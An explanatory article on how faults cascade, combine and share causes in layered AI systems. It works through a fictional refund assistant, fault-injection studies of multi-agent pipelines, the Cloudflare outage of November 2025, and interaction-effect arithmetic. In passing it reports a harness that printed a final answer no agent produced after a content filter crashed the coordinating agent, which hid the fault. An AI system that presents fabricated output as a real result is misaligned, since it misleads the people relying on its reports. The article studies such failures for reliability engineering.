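# Cascading and combined failures in complex AI systems, and which failures to deal with first

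## Layered AI systems and the kinds of failure they have

Many AI products consist of several programs that work together. When a customer types a request, a search program may fetch documents, a language model may write an answer, another model may check it, and ordinary software may act on the result. Engineers call such a product a compound AI system. The term comes from a post by the Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research lab, according to the survey *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (2025). Another survey, *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025), defines it as a system that tackles AI tasks with several interacting components. *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (2026) divides these components into models, which predict, classify or generate; algorithms, which follow fixed rules to route requests, judge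 outputs and enforce limits; and tools, such as databases and search indexes. A layered AI system is a compound system in which components act on one another's output.

Dependence between components creates failures that no component has on its own. Retrieving the wrong document in a search can lead to a wrong payment three steps later, and two small defects that never hurt anyone separately can hurt someone when they occur together.

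### A refund assistant

Take an online shop with an AI assistant for refund requests. The shop is fictional, and so are all the numbers about it. The assistant handles 10,000 requests a month and has five components:

- a document search, which finds the passages of the shop's refund policy that bear on a request;
- a drafting model, which reads the request and the passages and writes a decision;
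- a checking model, which compares the draft with the passages and either approves it or sends it back;
- a payment program, which is ordinary software and sends the money;
- a shared memory of past decisions, which the drafting model consults so that similar customers get similar treatment.

The team that runs the assistant has listed 40 failure modes, which are specific ways a component can fail. For example, the search might return an outdated policy, the drafting model might misread a date, or the payment program might pay the same customer twice.

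### Fault, error and failure

Specialists in dependable computing distinguish between "failure", "error" and "fault", which are nearly interchangeable in everyday speech. They mostly follow the definitions in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A failure is an event that occurs when the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error.

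Suppose the shop cut its return window from 60 days to 30 last spring, but nobody removed the old policy page from the search index. The old page is a fault, and it stays dormant for months because no request retrieves it. Then a customer asks to return a jacket after 45 days, and the search ranks the old page first. The fault is now active and has caused an error inside the search, a wrong passage at the top of its results. The search fails when it passes those results on.

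The drafting model now works from a bad input. In the words of Avižienis and colleagues, the "service failure of A appears as an external fault to B". The model applies the 60-day rule and drafts an approval, which is wrong even though it follows from the page. The checking model gets the same page, finds that the draft agrees with it, and approves. The payment program then sends $80. The program works correctly, but the assistant as a whole fails at this point because a customer receives money that the policy does not allow. The memory then stores the decision as a precedent, which is a new fault that stays dormant until a similar request arrives.

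So the labels depend on where one draws the boundary. The search's wrong result is a failure of the search, a fault for the drafting model, and still only an error inside the assistant, since no customer has seen its effects. Avižienis and colleagues allow for this by treating every component as a system with its own components, down to whatever level the analyst cares about. Researchers apply the scheme in the same way to current AI agents (language models that take steps towards a goal by using tools or sending messages). *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026), which covers agents that reach their tools through servers, treats a server failure as an external fault for the program that called the server.

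Many errors never become failures. According to Avižienis and colleagues, whether an error does so depends on the system's behaviour and its redundancy. The system may never use the incorrect state, or may overwrite it in time. Redundancy can also prevent a failure, even when nobody planned it. The shop built its memory for consistency, but if the memory had held a dozen refusals under the 30-day rule, the drafting model might have refused the jacket too, and the old page would have done no harm that day. The checking model is redundancy that the shop added on purpose. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) accounts for such checks by defining a safety-related failure as a wrong model output that a later step does not compensate for well enough to prevent an unsafe action. By that definition, a wrong draft leads to a failure only if the checking model also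 fails to compensate for it.

The word "adjudged" means that someone has to decide which cause to call the fault. It could be the old page, the employee who forgot to delete it, or the lack of a rule for retiring old pages. For a team making repairs, the sensible choice is usually the cause it can change.

### Cascades, combined failures and common causes

The jacket refund is a cascade, in which one fault starts a chain and each component's failure becomes the fault that makes the next one fail. Without the old page, the whole chain would not have happened. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the safety standard for electronics in cars, defines a cascading failure in nearly the same way, as the failure of one element that then causes another element to fail.

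A combined failure needs two or more faults at once. For example, a customer writes on 20 April about a purchase dated 03/04, by which the shop means 4 March. The drafting model reads the date as 3 April, so a purchase 47 days old looks 17 days old, and the model approves the refund. The checking model normally works out the date again and would send the draft back. But a bug makes it skip the date check for purchases in a foreign currency, and this customer paid in euros, so the refund goes out. Either fault alone would have been harmless, because a working check would have caught the misreading, and a draft based on the right date would have been correct even without the check.

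Engineers draw such cases as fault trees, diagrams that work backwards from an unwanted event to the faults behind it. IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis* describes the two main connectors, OR gates, which need any one of the events below them, and AND gates, which need all of them. A minimal cut set is a group of events that is enough to cause the unwanted event, but only if all of them occur. If the group contains just one event, that event is a single point of failure. For late returns, the old policy page is a single point of failure in the refund assistant because nothing downstream stops the error. The misread date and the skipped check form a minimal cut set of two.

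Avižienis and colleagues, the source of these definitions, hold that an external fault can cause an error only if the component already has an internal weakness, which they call a vulnerability and also count as a fault. Read strictly, this makes every cascade a combined failure. The drafting model, for example, approved the jacket both because the policy page was old and because the model had no means of telling that it was. A workable rule is to count missing protection as a second fault only where the protection was part of the component's job. The checking model's bug counts because checking dates was part of its job, but the drafting model's weakness does not, since nobody had asked it to verify the age of policy pages. This rule is hard to apply if the team never wrote down what each component should do.

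Records of real failures fairly often contain a second fault. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems and looked for the earliest fault that led to each failure. In 34 runs, a second fault, causally independent of the first, also reached the failure. These may not all be combined failures in the sense above, because the first fault might have produced some of the failures anyway. A language model annotated the runs, and the study reports no agreement figures from human annotators. Still, the result suggests that a search for a single cause of a failed run will often stop too early.

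In a common-cause failure, several components fail together from a single cause. Suppose the drafting model and the checking model both run on the same underlying model from the same provider, and the provider ships an update that makes it read 03/04 as 3 April. Both components now misread the date in the same way, so the check agrees with the draft and the refund goes out. The customer sees exactly what the euro customer saw, but a single update caused this failure, while the earlier one required two unrelated defects.

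The ISO vocabulary gives the example of a car that compares two temperature sensors and switches to a safe state if they differ by 5 °C or more. If both sensors drift together, the difference stays small and the comparison misses the fault. ISO calls this a common mode failure, meaning a common-cause failure where the components fail in the same way. Any check that works by comparison has this weakness, including one model checking another's draft.

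The jacket refund is hard to classify. The drafting model and the checking model both went wrong because of one old page, which looks like a common cause. But the page reached them because the search failed, which looks like a cascade. The ISO definitions do not immediately settle the question. Under these definitions, a common-cause failure must result "directly from a single specific event or root cause" and is not a cascading failure, but a cascading failure can be the root cause of a common-cause failure.

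The classification depends on which components we compare and whether the failure of one led to the failure of the other. The search and the drafting model failed in a cascade, because the search's failure caused the drafting model's. If the drafting model had somehow refused the jacket correctly, the checking model would still have had the old page and sent the correct draft back. Its failure therefore did not depend on the drafting model's failure, and the two models' failures have a common cause. If the system were designed so that the checking model saw only the drafting model's summary of the policy, a correct summary would have led to a correct check, and the failure would have cascaded from the search to the drafting model to the checking model.

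The distinction matters because the repairs differ. To address the common cause, the shop can give the checking model its own source for the policy. That would not help a checking model that never looks past the summary. The distinction also affects how a team records dependencies. Reliability studies of nuclear plants, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) describes them, enter dependencies as common-cause events only if the model of the plant does not already show their mechanisms. If a team draws the search as a box with arrows to both models, its diagram already includes the dependency. Without the search in the diagram, the team has to add a common cause by hand, or it will wrongly treat the two models as independent.

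### Forty failure modes and a short repair budget

A team can list single failure modes. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) describes one way to do this for systems in which people and AI work together. The analyst draws a diagram of who passes what to whom, then asks standard questions about each hand-over: how often is the output acceptable, how much does it change when the input barely changes, and what happens near the edge of the conditions the system was designed for? In the paper's fictional example, an AI recommends landing sequences to air traffic controllers, and the analyst finds failures such as a recommendation that keeps changing and one that the controller cannot understand. The analyst then traces each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects. Teams can also use published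 catalogues. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) describes 17 failure modes, 11 of which involve an attacker. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) sorts the failures of multi-step agents by who is responsible, what went wrong, at which stage, and which capability was involved.

Such a list will have gaps, often in the plain software between the models. In 26 of 58 runs in one part of a public collection, Wang and colleagues found that the model provider's content filter had rejected a call and crashed the coordinating agent. In 25 of them, the surrounding program then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. These counts come from a text scan of the logs and do not depend on the language-model annotator. In the collection, 21 of those 25 runs are labeled as another agent's fault. A team that lists failure modes only for its models would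 leave this failure out.

Still, people can find and fill gaps in a list of 40 failure modes, but they can't check every combination. Forty modes make 780 pairs and more than a trillion combinations of all sizes. The refund team can examine only a tiny fraction of these, and its existing tests may not help much. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025) describes system-level failures as often hidden, interacting and hard to detect with existing tests. The team also can't assume that the combinations it leaves out are minor. Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002) warn in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, written for NASA, that several likely and almost harmless events can together produce a severe outcome, and that such scenarios are often worse for safety than a rare, severe single mishap. They present this as a lesson from practice and give no count. Meanwhile, the assistant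 still handles 10,000 requests a month, and the team must choose what to repair, with time for perhaps five repairs before the next release.

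## How a fault spreads from one component to others

How much a failure mode matters depends partly on what happens after the component fails. An outdated passage does no harm if the drafting model doesn't use it, but if a decision based on it enters the shared memory, that decision can lead to wrong refunds for months. A team with time for five repairs therefore needs some idea of how far each failure spreads.

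A fault spreads in two main ways. A component can produce output that is wrong but looks normal, which the next component then uses. This usually goes unnoticed for a while. A component can also crash, slow down or send out more work than others can handle, and the components that depend on it then stop. This usually sets off alarms, though they may go off at a component other than the one at fault.

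### Wrong output that looks right

Take the old policy page again. Suppose the search returns it in 1% of requests, or 100 of the month's 10,000. The drafting model adopts the old rule in 80% of these and writes 80 wrong approvals. The checking model passes half of them. (In the other half, say, the search has returned the new page as well, and the checking model notices the conflict.) So the shop makes 40 wrong payments a month:

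10,000 × 0.01 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 40

The last two rates apply only to requests that have already gone wrong. A checking model that catches 95% of ordinary bad drafts may still pass half of the drafts for these requests, because its evidence includes the old page and the two models' errors tend to coincide.

The memory adds a loop. It stores each wrong decision as a precedent, and the drafting model may follow that precedent in a later request. Let r be the average number of further wrong payments that one stored wrong decision directly causes. The first 40 then cause 40r more, which cause 40r² more, and so on:

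40 + 40r + 40r² + 40r³ + … = 40/(1 − r), if r is below 1

At r = 0.5 the total is 80, and at r = 0.9 it is 400. At r = 1, each round of wrong payments causes another of the same size. Above 1, each round is larger than the last until someone intervenes. Epidemiologists use the same sum for outbreaks in which each patient infects r others.

Like the 40, r is a product of several rates. If a stored decision comes up in 2.5 later requests on average, the drafting model follows it in 40% of them, and the checking model passes half of the resulting drafts, then r = 2.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5. The checking model therefore affects both the first 40 payments and every later round. If the shop improves it so that it passes a quarter of the wrong drafts instead of half, the first round falls to 20 and r falls to 0.25.

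| r with the current checking model | Total wrong payments | Total if it passes half as many wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80 | 27 |
| 0.9 | 400 | 36 |
| 1.2 | grows until someone intervenes | 50 |

The same improvement helps a system with a strong loop far more. But such a system is also hard to predict, because when r is near 1, a small error in r changes the total a lot. The total is 267 at r = 0.85 and 800 at r = 0.95. The team would have to trace several hundred stored decisions to tell these two values of r apart.

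The loop also affects the repair. Deleting the old page prevents new first-round errors, but the precedents stay in memory. They soon stop doing damage if r is 0.5, but if r is 1 or more, the wrong payments continue even without the page, and the shop has to clean the memory too.

In practice, r would not stay constant. Correct decisions also accumulate in the memory and make the wrong ones less influential, but customers might tell each other that the shop accepts late returns.

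### Measuring how agents pass errors on

The rates in the refund example are fictional. To measure such rates in real systems, researchers mostly use fault injection, which means putting a known fault into the system and comparing the result with an undisturbed run. Waiting for natural faults is often impractical. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) points out that many faults in the messages between agents are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to reproduce in a live system.

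*From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to predict how faults spread. It compares six ways of connecting agents: one after another, voting in parallel, debate, a hierarchy, a limited number of feedback rounds, and a mesh. The agents ran on three Qwen models with 9, 14 and 122 billion parameters. In the main experiments, they answered questions from the HotpotQA dataset, each of which requires facts from several Wikipedia articles.

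The researchers ran each question with and without an injected error. Another language model then compared the two runs and scored, from 0 to 1, how much each agent's input and output had changed. It gave separate scores for four kinds of error: factual errors, hallucinations, unfaithfulness to sources, and irrelevance. The change at any point in the system is therefore a list of four numbers, x. For each agent, the researchers fitted two equations:

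x_in = A f

x_out = M x_in

Here f contains all the changes that can reach the agent, from the injected error and from earlier agents' messages. The matrix A describes how much of these changes enters the agent's input, and M describes how much of the change in the input carries over to the output. An agent damps errors if the numbers in M are small and amplifies them if they are large. M can also turn one kind of error into another, for example when an agent that receives a wrong date writes an irrelevant answer. To predict the effect of a new error, the researchers measured the change where it entered the system and then applied the fitted matrices agent by agent, without looking at what the later agents received or wrote.

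In a version with one number instead of four, suppose a wrong policy passage changes the drafting model's input by 1 and its draft by 0.8. The checking model's input changes by 0.6 times the change in the draft, plus 0.4 if the checking model also gets the passage. Its verdict changes by half as much as its input. If only the drafting model gets the wrong passage, the verdict changes by 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.24. If both models get it, the verdict changes by 0.5 × (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4) = 0.44, because the error also reaches the checking model directly.

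For a whole workflow, Yu and colleagues collect the effects of each agent's output on later agents in one large matrix, W. All the paths together contribute

I + W + W² + … + W^L

where I stands for changes before any hand-over, W² covers paths with two hand-overs, and L is the number of hand-overs on the longest path. This is the sum from the refund example with a matrix in place of r. But it always ends, because a workflow with a fixed number of steps has a longest path. A memory that feeds future requests has none.

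On questions that the researchers had not used for fitting, the predictions ranked the experimental conditions from least to most affected in nearly the right order. The rank correlation with the measured changes was between 0.83 and 0.85 for the three models, where 1 would be a perfect match. A simpler regression that ignored the workflow and predicted the final output directly from the injected error reached only 0.36 to 0.58, so knowing how the agents connect helps with prediction.

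The method is much worse at predicting how large the changes are. Its average error was 0.22 to 0.24 on the scale from 0 to 1, against 0.25 to 0.26 for the simpler regression. The measurements may also be biased, because the model that scored the changes received notes about the injected error. It was told not to use them as evidence, but Yu and colleagues concede that the procedure was "not fully label-blind". A change in the output isn't always harmful, since an agent can change a wrong answer into a right one.

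The team's simpler accuracy measurements are more useful for a designer. Accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the model, when the error was in the shared input and reached every agent that received it, compared with about 2 to 4 points when only one agent saw the error. The largest model was the most accurate without an injected error, but it still lost 21 to 33 points when the error was in the shared input. For the refund team, this suggests that a bad page in a shared index deserves more attention than an equally bad message to a single model.

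The exact figures may not carry over to better systems. These models are modest by the standards of 2026, and their accuracy was low to begin with. In the mesh, the 14-billion-parameter model fell from 38% correct to 8%, and in the feedback workflow from 34% to 28%. A system that already gets most questions wrong has few correct answers to lose, which may partly explain why an error at a single agent appears to do so little.

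### Whether longer chains amplify or correct errors

Experiments have given conflicting results on whether longer chains of agents perform better or worse. Longer chains should perform worse if every agent passes on the mistakes it received and adds its own, but they could perform better if every agent also corrects some mistakes.

*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) found that errors shrank as answers passed along a chain of agents. The researchers ran 250 chains of two agents and 250 of three, on ten topics such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each agent received the original prompt and all previous answers, then wrote a new answer. The researchers split the answers into single claims and scored how poorly each claim was supported, from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). In the chains of three, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272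 for the last.

They also followed individual claims from one agent to the next. The next agent corrected the claim in 35.2% of cases and made a bad claim less bad in 19.4%. Bad claims survived in 21.3% of cases and got worse in only 7.3%. But the next agent deleted the claim in 11.4% of cases and "overcorrected" it in 3.8%, meaning it spoiled or needlessly removed something true. Part of the improvement therefore came from leaving things out. Factual accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769.

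The main result, a fall from 0.422 to 0.272, could be due to the agent's position in the chain, to the model, or to both. The published averages fit a design in which GPT-5.3 always went first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama 3 70B third. For example, Llama's average score matches the third agent's to six decimal places.

A second comparison by Jamshidi and colleagues varied the order of the models. GPT-5.3 seems to have benefited from seeing earlier answers, since its score improved from about 0.418 at the start of a chain to 0.326 and 0.338 at the end. The choice of the last model also seems to have mattered, since the final score was 0.263 or 0.271 with Llama at the end.

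In other experiments, chains of agents lost the most performance when one agent was faulty. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, tested six multi-agent systems on writing code, solving maths problems, translating and judging texts. They used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, both now old models, and made one agent faulty at a time, either by rewriting its instructions or by putting errors into its messages. Performance fell by 23.7 points in linear systems, where each agent passes its work to the next, by 10.5 points in flat systems, where agents discuss the work, and by 5.5 points in hierarchical systems. The researchers think the hierarchies did well because the agent at the top sees several versions of the answer.

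Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-FIRE*, injected 15 types of fault into three systems running on newer models, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3. MetaGPT writes software in a fixed sequence of roles. Table-Critic answers questions about tables and has a critic that sends faulty answers back for revision. In Camel, two agents work together to shop on a simulated website. The researchers first recorded which tasks each system could solve, then counted how many it still solved with the fault. After they injected an unworkable plan, MetaGPT still solved 44% of those tasks with DeepSeek-V3 and 56% with GPT-5. Table-Critic still solved more than 89% with either model.

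Both studies conclude that linear systems are fragile, but neither separates the effect of the structure from the effect of the task. In Jia and colleagues' experiments, each system had its own kind of task, and the linear one wrote code. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, a faulty agent lowered performance most on code, by 22.6 points, compared with only 4.7 on translation. One of their two linear systems and one of their two flat ones only wrote code, while both hierarchical systems did all four tasks. Some of the apparent fragility of linear systems may therefore come from the code tasks, since one wrong line can make a whole program fail.

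*AgentAsk* (2025) also supports the pessimistic view. Annotators reviewed 824 logs of multi-agent systems message by message, and the paper concludes that errors passed along a chain of agents are a fundamental cause of failures. But an audit that looks for the causes of failures mostly finds errors that no agent caught, so designers can't use it to estimate what share of errors later agents would catch.

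The studies most likely disagree because the later agents had different jobs. In *Hallucination Cascade*, each agent repeated the same task and could see the original prompt, so every hand-over was also a check. In a software pipeline, the programmer builds on the design and usually doesn't reconsider it, so an error in the design becomes an error in the program. The refund assistant's checking model can correct drafts because it sees the policy itself. None of these studies varied the length of a chain while keeping the models, task and roles the same, so nobody has shown that length alone makes errors grow or shrink.

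Even where agents correct errors, each additional agent should help less. Jamshidi and colleagues propose a simple model in which each agent keeps a fraction α of the previous error score and the vagueness of the prompt adds a fixed amount δ. If α is below 1, the score approaches δ/(1 − α), which is the refund formula again. With α = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, for example, it levels off at 0.2. The published results cover only chains of two and three agents, which are too short to show whether real chains level off.

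### What stops a plausible error

Agents recover from many errors, but mostly from their own. *MASIF* (2026) classifies what happened to intermediate errors in multi-agent systems. The agent that made the error corrected it in 20.3% of cases and worked around it in 14.3%. A managing agent intervened in 9.8%, and another agent further down the line repaired the error in only 1.4%. The refund team should therefore assume that a component will pass an error on unless catching that error is part of its job.

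Having agents check messages for errors can work well. Huang and colleagues told agents to challenge the messages they received and added an inspector that reviewed and corrected messages. In the two most vulnerable systems they tried this on, the combination recovered up to 96.4% of the lost performance. In a few settings, injected errors improved the results, by up to 12.1% in a system where agents debate. Perhaps an error sometimes prompts the other agents to look more closely at an answer they would otherwise have accepted.

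An instruction to trust other agents helps faults spread. When Jia and colleagues told agents to accept another agent's output without checking it, MetaGPT's success rate fell to zero. Table-Critic still solved 71% of its earlier tasks with DeepSeek-V3 but only 6% with GPT-5, although GPT-5 is the stronger model. The researchers attribute the difference to GPT-5 following the bad instruction more strictly. Upgrading the model that checks outputs may therefore make the checks worse if its instructions are bad.

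Shared storage can reduce errors or amplify them. MetaGPT keeps its agents' messages in a common pool. When Jia and colleagues removed essential information from what an agent received, later agents could look it up there, and the system still solved more than 90% of its tasks. Camel has no such pool and solved about 67%. The refund assistant's memory is also shared storage, but it holds the assistant's own conclusions, which the drafting model uses as evidence. If the memory also recorded which version of the policy each decision used, the drafting model could at least identify outdated precedents.

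To remove an error, a team also has to find where it started, and the component that looks worst is often not the source. Yu and colleagues disabled the first agent in a workflow and tried to identify it from how the behaviour of all the agents changed. Picking the agent whose behaviour had changed most was correct in 43% of cases. Subtracting the changes each agent had inherited from earlier agents raised this to 77%.

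Errors and unwanted behaviour can also spread through connections that no diagram of the system shows. Suppose the shop runs several copies of the drafting model, each meant to work alone, but all of them can read and write the same folder of temporary files. If one copy leaves a note there that late returns are acceptable, the others may find and follow it. Anyone who estimated the risk from each copy separately would miss this.

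### Crashes, delays and overload

The Cloudflare outage on 18 November 2025 shows how a fault spreads when components stop working. Cloudflare's network sits between millions of websites and their visitors, speeding up pages and blocking attacks. One component is a machine-learning model that estimates whether a request comes from a person or a bot. The outage began with a file that feeds this model, according to the report Cloudflare (2025) published the same day.

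The file lists the features, or traits of a request, that the model uses. A database query generates it every few minutes, and Cloudflare sends it to every machine in its network. That morning, engineers changed the permissions in the database. The query did not specify which database to read from, so after the change it returned many entries more than once. The program that reads the file had reserved memory for 200 features, which seemed ample for a list of about 60, but the new file exceeded that limit. (Cloudflare says the file doubled, but a list of 60 would have to more than triple to pass 200.) The program had no way to handle an oversized file, so it crashed, and visitors saw error pages.

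Other services then failed because they depended on the same software. Workers KV, a storage service, and Access, which controls logins to companies' internal applications, both returned errors. Turnstile, a test that tells people from bots, did not load. Cloudflare's own dashboard uses Turnstile on its login page, so most customers could not log in to change their settings. The debugging tools collect extra information about every unexpected error, and there were so many errors that the tools used enough computing power to slow down the traffic that was still getting through.

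The same file crashed the newer version of the software but caused the older version, which some customers were still using, to give every request a bot score of zero. That score was plausible but wrong, and sites that blocked bots would have turned away many real visitors.

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers change the database permissions |
| 11:20 or 11:28 | Customers' traffic starts to fail (Cloudflare gives both times) |
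| 11:32 | Engineers start to investigate, first looking at Workers KV |
| 13:05 | Workers KV and Access switch to an older version of the software, and the impact shrinks |
| 13:37 | The team is confident that the feature file is the trigger and works on restoring an old copy |
| 14:24 | The team stops the creation and distribution of new files |
| 14:30 | A correct file goes out, and most services recover |
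| 14:40–15:30 | A backlog of logins slows the dashboard again |
| 17:06 | All services work normally |

ThousandEyes (2025), a company that monitors networks from outside, saw services fail from about 11:30.

The engineers took about two hours to identify the file as the trigger, partly because the symptoms looked like an attack. The permission change was reaching the database servers gradually, so each new file was good or bad depending on which server had produced it. As a result, the network kept recovering and failing again, which is unusual for an internal fault. Cloudflare's status page also went down by coincidence, even though it runs on another company's infrastructure. Some engineers therefore thought that someone was attacking both at once, and there had been several very large attacks in the preceding weeks. The first obvious symptom was in Workers KV, so the team tried to reduce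 the load on that service, although its problems were caused by a failure elsewhere.

The dashboard failed a second time after the engineers had replaced the bad file. Customers who had been unable to log in all tried again, many of them repeatedly, and according to the Cloudflare report, this backlog and the retries caused the new slowdown. The team ended the slowdown by adding capacity. Without that, the backlog might have cleared by itself, or the retries might have kept the dashboard slow for much longer.

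A metastable failure keeps itself going after its trigger is gone. Suppose the company that hosts the drafting model can answer 100 requests a second and normally receives 70 from all its customers. Each customer's program waits ten seconds for an answer before trying again, up to three times. A fault stops the service for a minute, so every request times out and is retried, and the load rises to as much as 280 a second. When the service resumes, it answers requests in order, but the queue is so long that each program has stopped waiting by the time its answer is ready. Almost none of the answers are used, and the retries keep the queue full. As with the refund memory at r = 1 or more, removing the original fault does not end the failure. Someone has to reject requests, add a lot of capacity or stop the retries. If the programs had limited their retries to a tenth of normal traffic, the load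 would have been 77 a second, and the queue would have drained.

Fixed rules in ordinary software can prevent much of this. Jia and colleagues flooded MetaGPT, the only system they tested this way, with duplicate messages, sent messages in circles and delivered them to the wrong agents. MetaGPT still solved more than 93% of its earlier tasks, because its code discards duplicates, detects loops and gives agents only messages from relevant roles. MetaGPT and Table-Critic also coped well with most faulty tool calls, since the tool returned an error message and the agent tried again. When Jia and colleagues injected hallucinations, there was no error message, and MetaGPT solved only 23% of its tasks with DeepSeek-V3 and 45% with GPT-5.

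Retries can turn a delay into a wrong action. If the refund assistant's payment program sends the money but its confirmation arrives late, a second attempt may pay the customer twice. The shop can avoid this by giving each refund its own number and refusing a second payment under the same number.

A similar choice arises when the search is down. The assistant can stop, which leaves customers waiting for their refunds, or the drafting model can decide without the policy, which may give customers wrong answers. The second option keeps the service running but hides the fault. In the runs that Wang and colleagues examined, a content filter crashed the coordinating agent and the surrounding program printed an answer anyway. The designers had in effect chosen the second option, probably without meaning to.

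## Combined failures: harm that needs more than one fault

The jacket refund came from one fault, the old policy page, while the euro customer's refund needed both a misread date and a skipped check. The shop's accounts record both only as money lost. To choose repairs, the team has to know how much of a loss each fault causes on its own and how much they cause only in combination.

### The interaction effect

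Let L be the shop's loss in a month. L(0) is the loss with neither fault present, L(A) and L(B) are the losses with only one of them, and L(AB) is the loss with both. Fault A alone adds L(A) − L(0), fault B alone adds L(B) − L(0), and the two together add L(AB) − L(0). The interaction effect is the harm they do together minus the harm each does alone:

[L(AB) − L(0)] − [L(A) − L(0)] − [L(B) − L(0)] = L(AB) − L(A) − L(B) + L(0)

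Epidemiologists use the same formula for diseases with two risk factors. Kowall, Stang and Rathmann (2025), in *Interaction and Effect Modification in Clinical and Epidemiological Studies*, call the result the interaction contrast.

Suppose ordinary mistakes cost the shop $1,000 a month. Here are three pairs of faults:

| Fault A | Fault B | L(0) | L(A) | L(B) | L(AB) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
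| Some customers get paid twice | Old policy page | $1,000 | $1,800 | $4,200 | $5,000 | $0 |
| Misread dates | Skipped date check | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $5,000 | +$4,000 |
| Payment program blocks late refunds | Old policy page | $1,000 | $1,500 | $4,200 | $1,500 | −$3,200 |

In the top row, which leaves out the memory, the payment program pays ten customers twice, at $80 each, and the old page causes 40 wrong payments to other customers. The total loss is the sum of the two. In the middle row, both faults occur together in 50 requests a month, and each of these requests costs $80. In the bottom row, a bug in the payment program blocks every refund for a purchase more than 30 days old. That costs $500 in complaints from customers whose goods were defective, but it stops all the wrong payments that the old page would cause.

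The top two pairs of faults each leave the shop with a loss of $5,000, but they call for different repairs. Stopping the double payments saves $800, and the shop has to delete the old page as well to save the other $3,200. For the misread dates and the skipped check, either repair alone saves the full $4,000, and making both saves no more. A team that tried these two repairs separately and added up the savings would get $8,000, twice the actual harm from that pair.

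Two faults merely overlap in time if they are present in the same weeks and their interaction effect is zero. Masking means that one fault, fix or recovery hides the effect of another fault, as the blocked payments hide the effect of the old page. If the shop repairs the payment program first, its monthly loss rises from $1,500 to $4,200, and the team may well think the repair was a mistake. Al-Bataineh points out in *Debugging the Undebuggable* (2025) that automated repair tools may likewise reject a correct patch because it reveals a second fault, which then makes other tests fail.

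A negative interaction effect can also mean that either fault alone is enough to cause the harm. Suppose the search index contains two copies of the old page, and either copy alone misleads the drafting model in the same 40 requests. Deleting one copy then changes nothing, and the team may wrongly conclude that the page was never the problem.

The formula can't detect masking when a fault hides the evidence of harm without preventing it. If a logging fault stops the shop from recording wrong payments, the shop loses as much money as before, so the interaction effect is zero, but nobody notices the loss.

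Al-Bataineh also defines "synergy", a failure that neither fault causes by itself, which is close to a combined failure. However, his formal definition as written contradicts itself, because it requires each fault to cause an observable failure when it occurs alone and also to cause none.

### When a positive interaction is unremarkable

In a system with checks, two faults can have a positive interaction effect simply because their effects multiply, even if the components don't affect each other in some obscure way. Suppose the drafting model gets 1% of 10,000 monthly requests wrong and the checking model misses 5% of the wrong drafts, which results in 5 wrong payments a month. A fault that triples the number of wrong drafts raises this to 15. A fault that makes the checking model miss half of them raises it to 50. With both faults there are 150 wrong payments, so the interaction effect is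 150 − 15 − 50 + 5 = 90. Each fault multiplies the number of wrong payments by the same factor, 3 or 10, whether or not the other fault is present. A fault that produces errors and a fault that lets errors through will normally have a positive interaction effect for this reason alone.

Whether two factors interact, and in which direction, can depend on whether their effects are added or multiplied. In the lung cancer data used in *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014), the risk was 0.11% for people who neither smoked nor had been exposed to asbestos, 0.67% with asbestos alone, 0.95% with smoking alone and 4.5% with both. The combined risk is almost 3 percentage points higher than it would be if the separate increases simply added up, so the additive interaction is positive. But smoking alone multiplied the risk by 8.6 and asbestos alone by 6.1, so if the effects multiplied,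 both together would raise it by a factor of about 53. The actual factor was 41, so the multiplicative interaction is negative. If both factors have any effect, at least one of the two methods will show an interaction, so saying only that two faults "interact" conveys very little.

When resources are limited, VanderWeele and Knol recommend the additive comparison, which uses differences in risk rather than ratios. In these data, removing asbestos would prevent about 36 cases among 1,000 smokers but only about 6 among 1,000 non-smokers, even though asbestos multiplies the non-smokers' risk by more. The same comparison suits the refund team, which wants to save as many dollars as it can with five repairs.

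Even if few pairs of faults interact, many programs can contain an interaction, because one program can contain many pairs. *An insight of double faults interactions in program* describes an experiment that put two faults at a time into a standard set of small test programs. The faults interfered with each other in less than 1% of pairs, and masking was more common than joint failure. The survey *Spectrum-based Software Fault Localization* (2016) cites two studies that counted programs instead, and found interference in 67% and 80% of those they examined. If 1% of the refund assistant's 780 pairs interacted, the team would have about eight interacting pairs to deal with.

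### A test of every subset

To calculate the interaction effect between two faults, a team needs to measure four losses, one with neither fault present, one with each fault alone, and one with both. Three faults require eight measurements, and each further fault doubles the number.

*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) reports a complete test of this kind, but with five useful components instead of faults: planning, tools, memory, structured reasoning and reflection (asking the model to assess its own last step). Liu ran an agent with each of the 32 possible subsets on 100 HotpotQA questions and scored the answers from 0 to 1. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the agent scored 0.047 with no components, 0.284 with tools, 0.050 with reflection and 0.212 with both. The formula gives 0.212 − 0.284 − 0.050 + 0.047 = −0.075. Because these are scores, not losses, the negative result means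 that the combination did worse than the separate effects would suggest. With a 70-billion-parameter model, the same calculation gives +0.094, so the combination did better than the separate effects would suggest.

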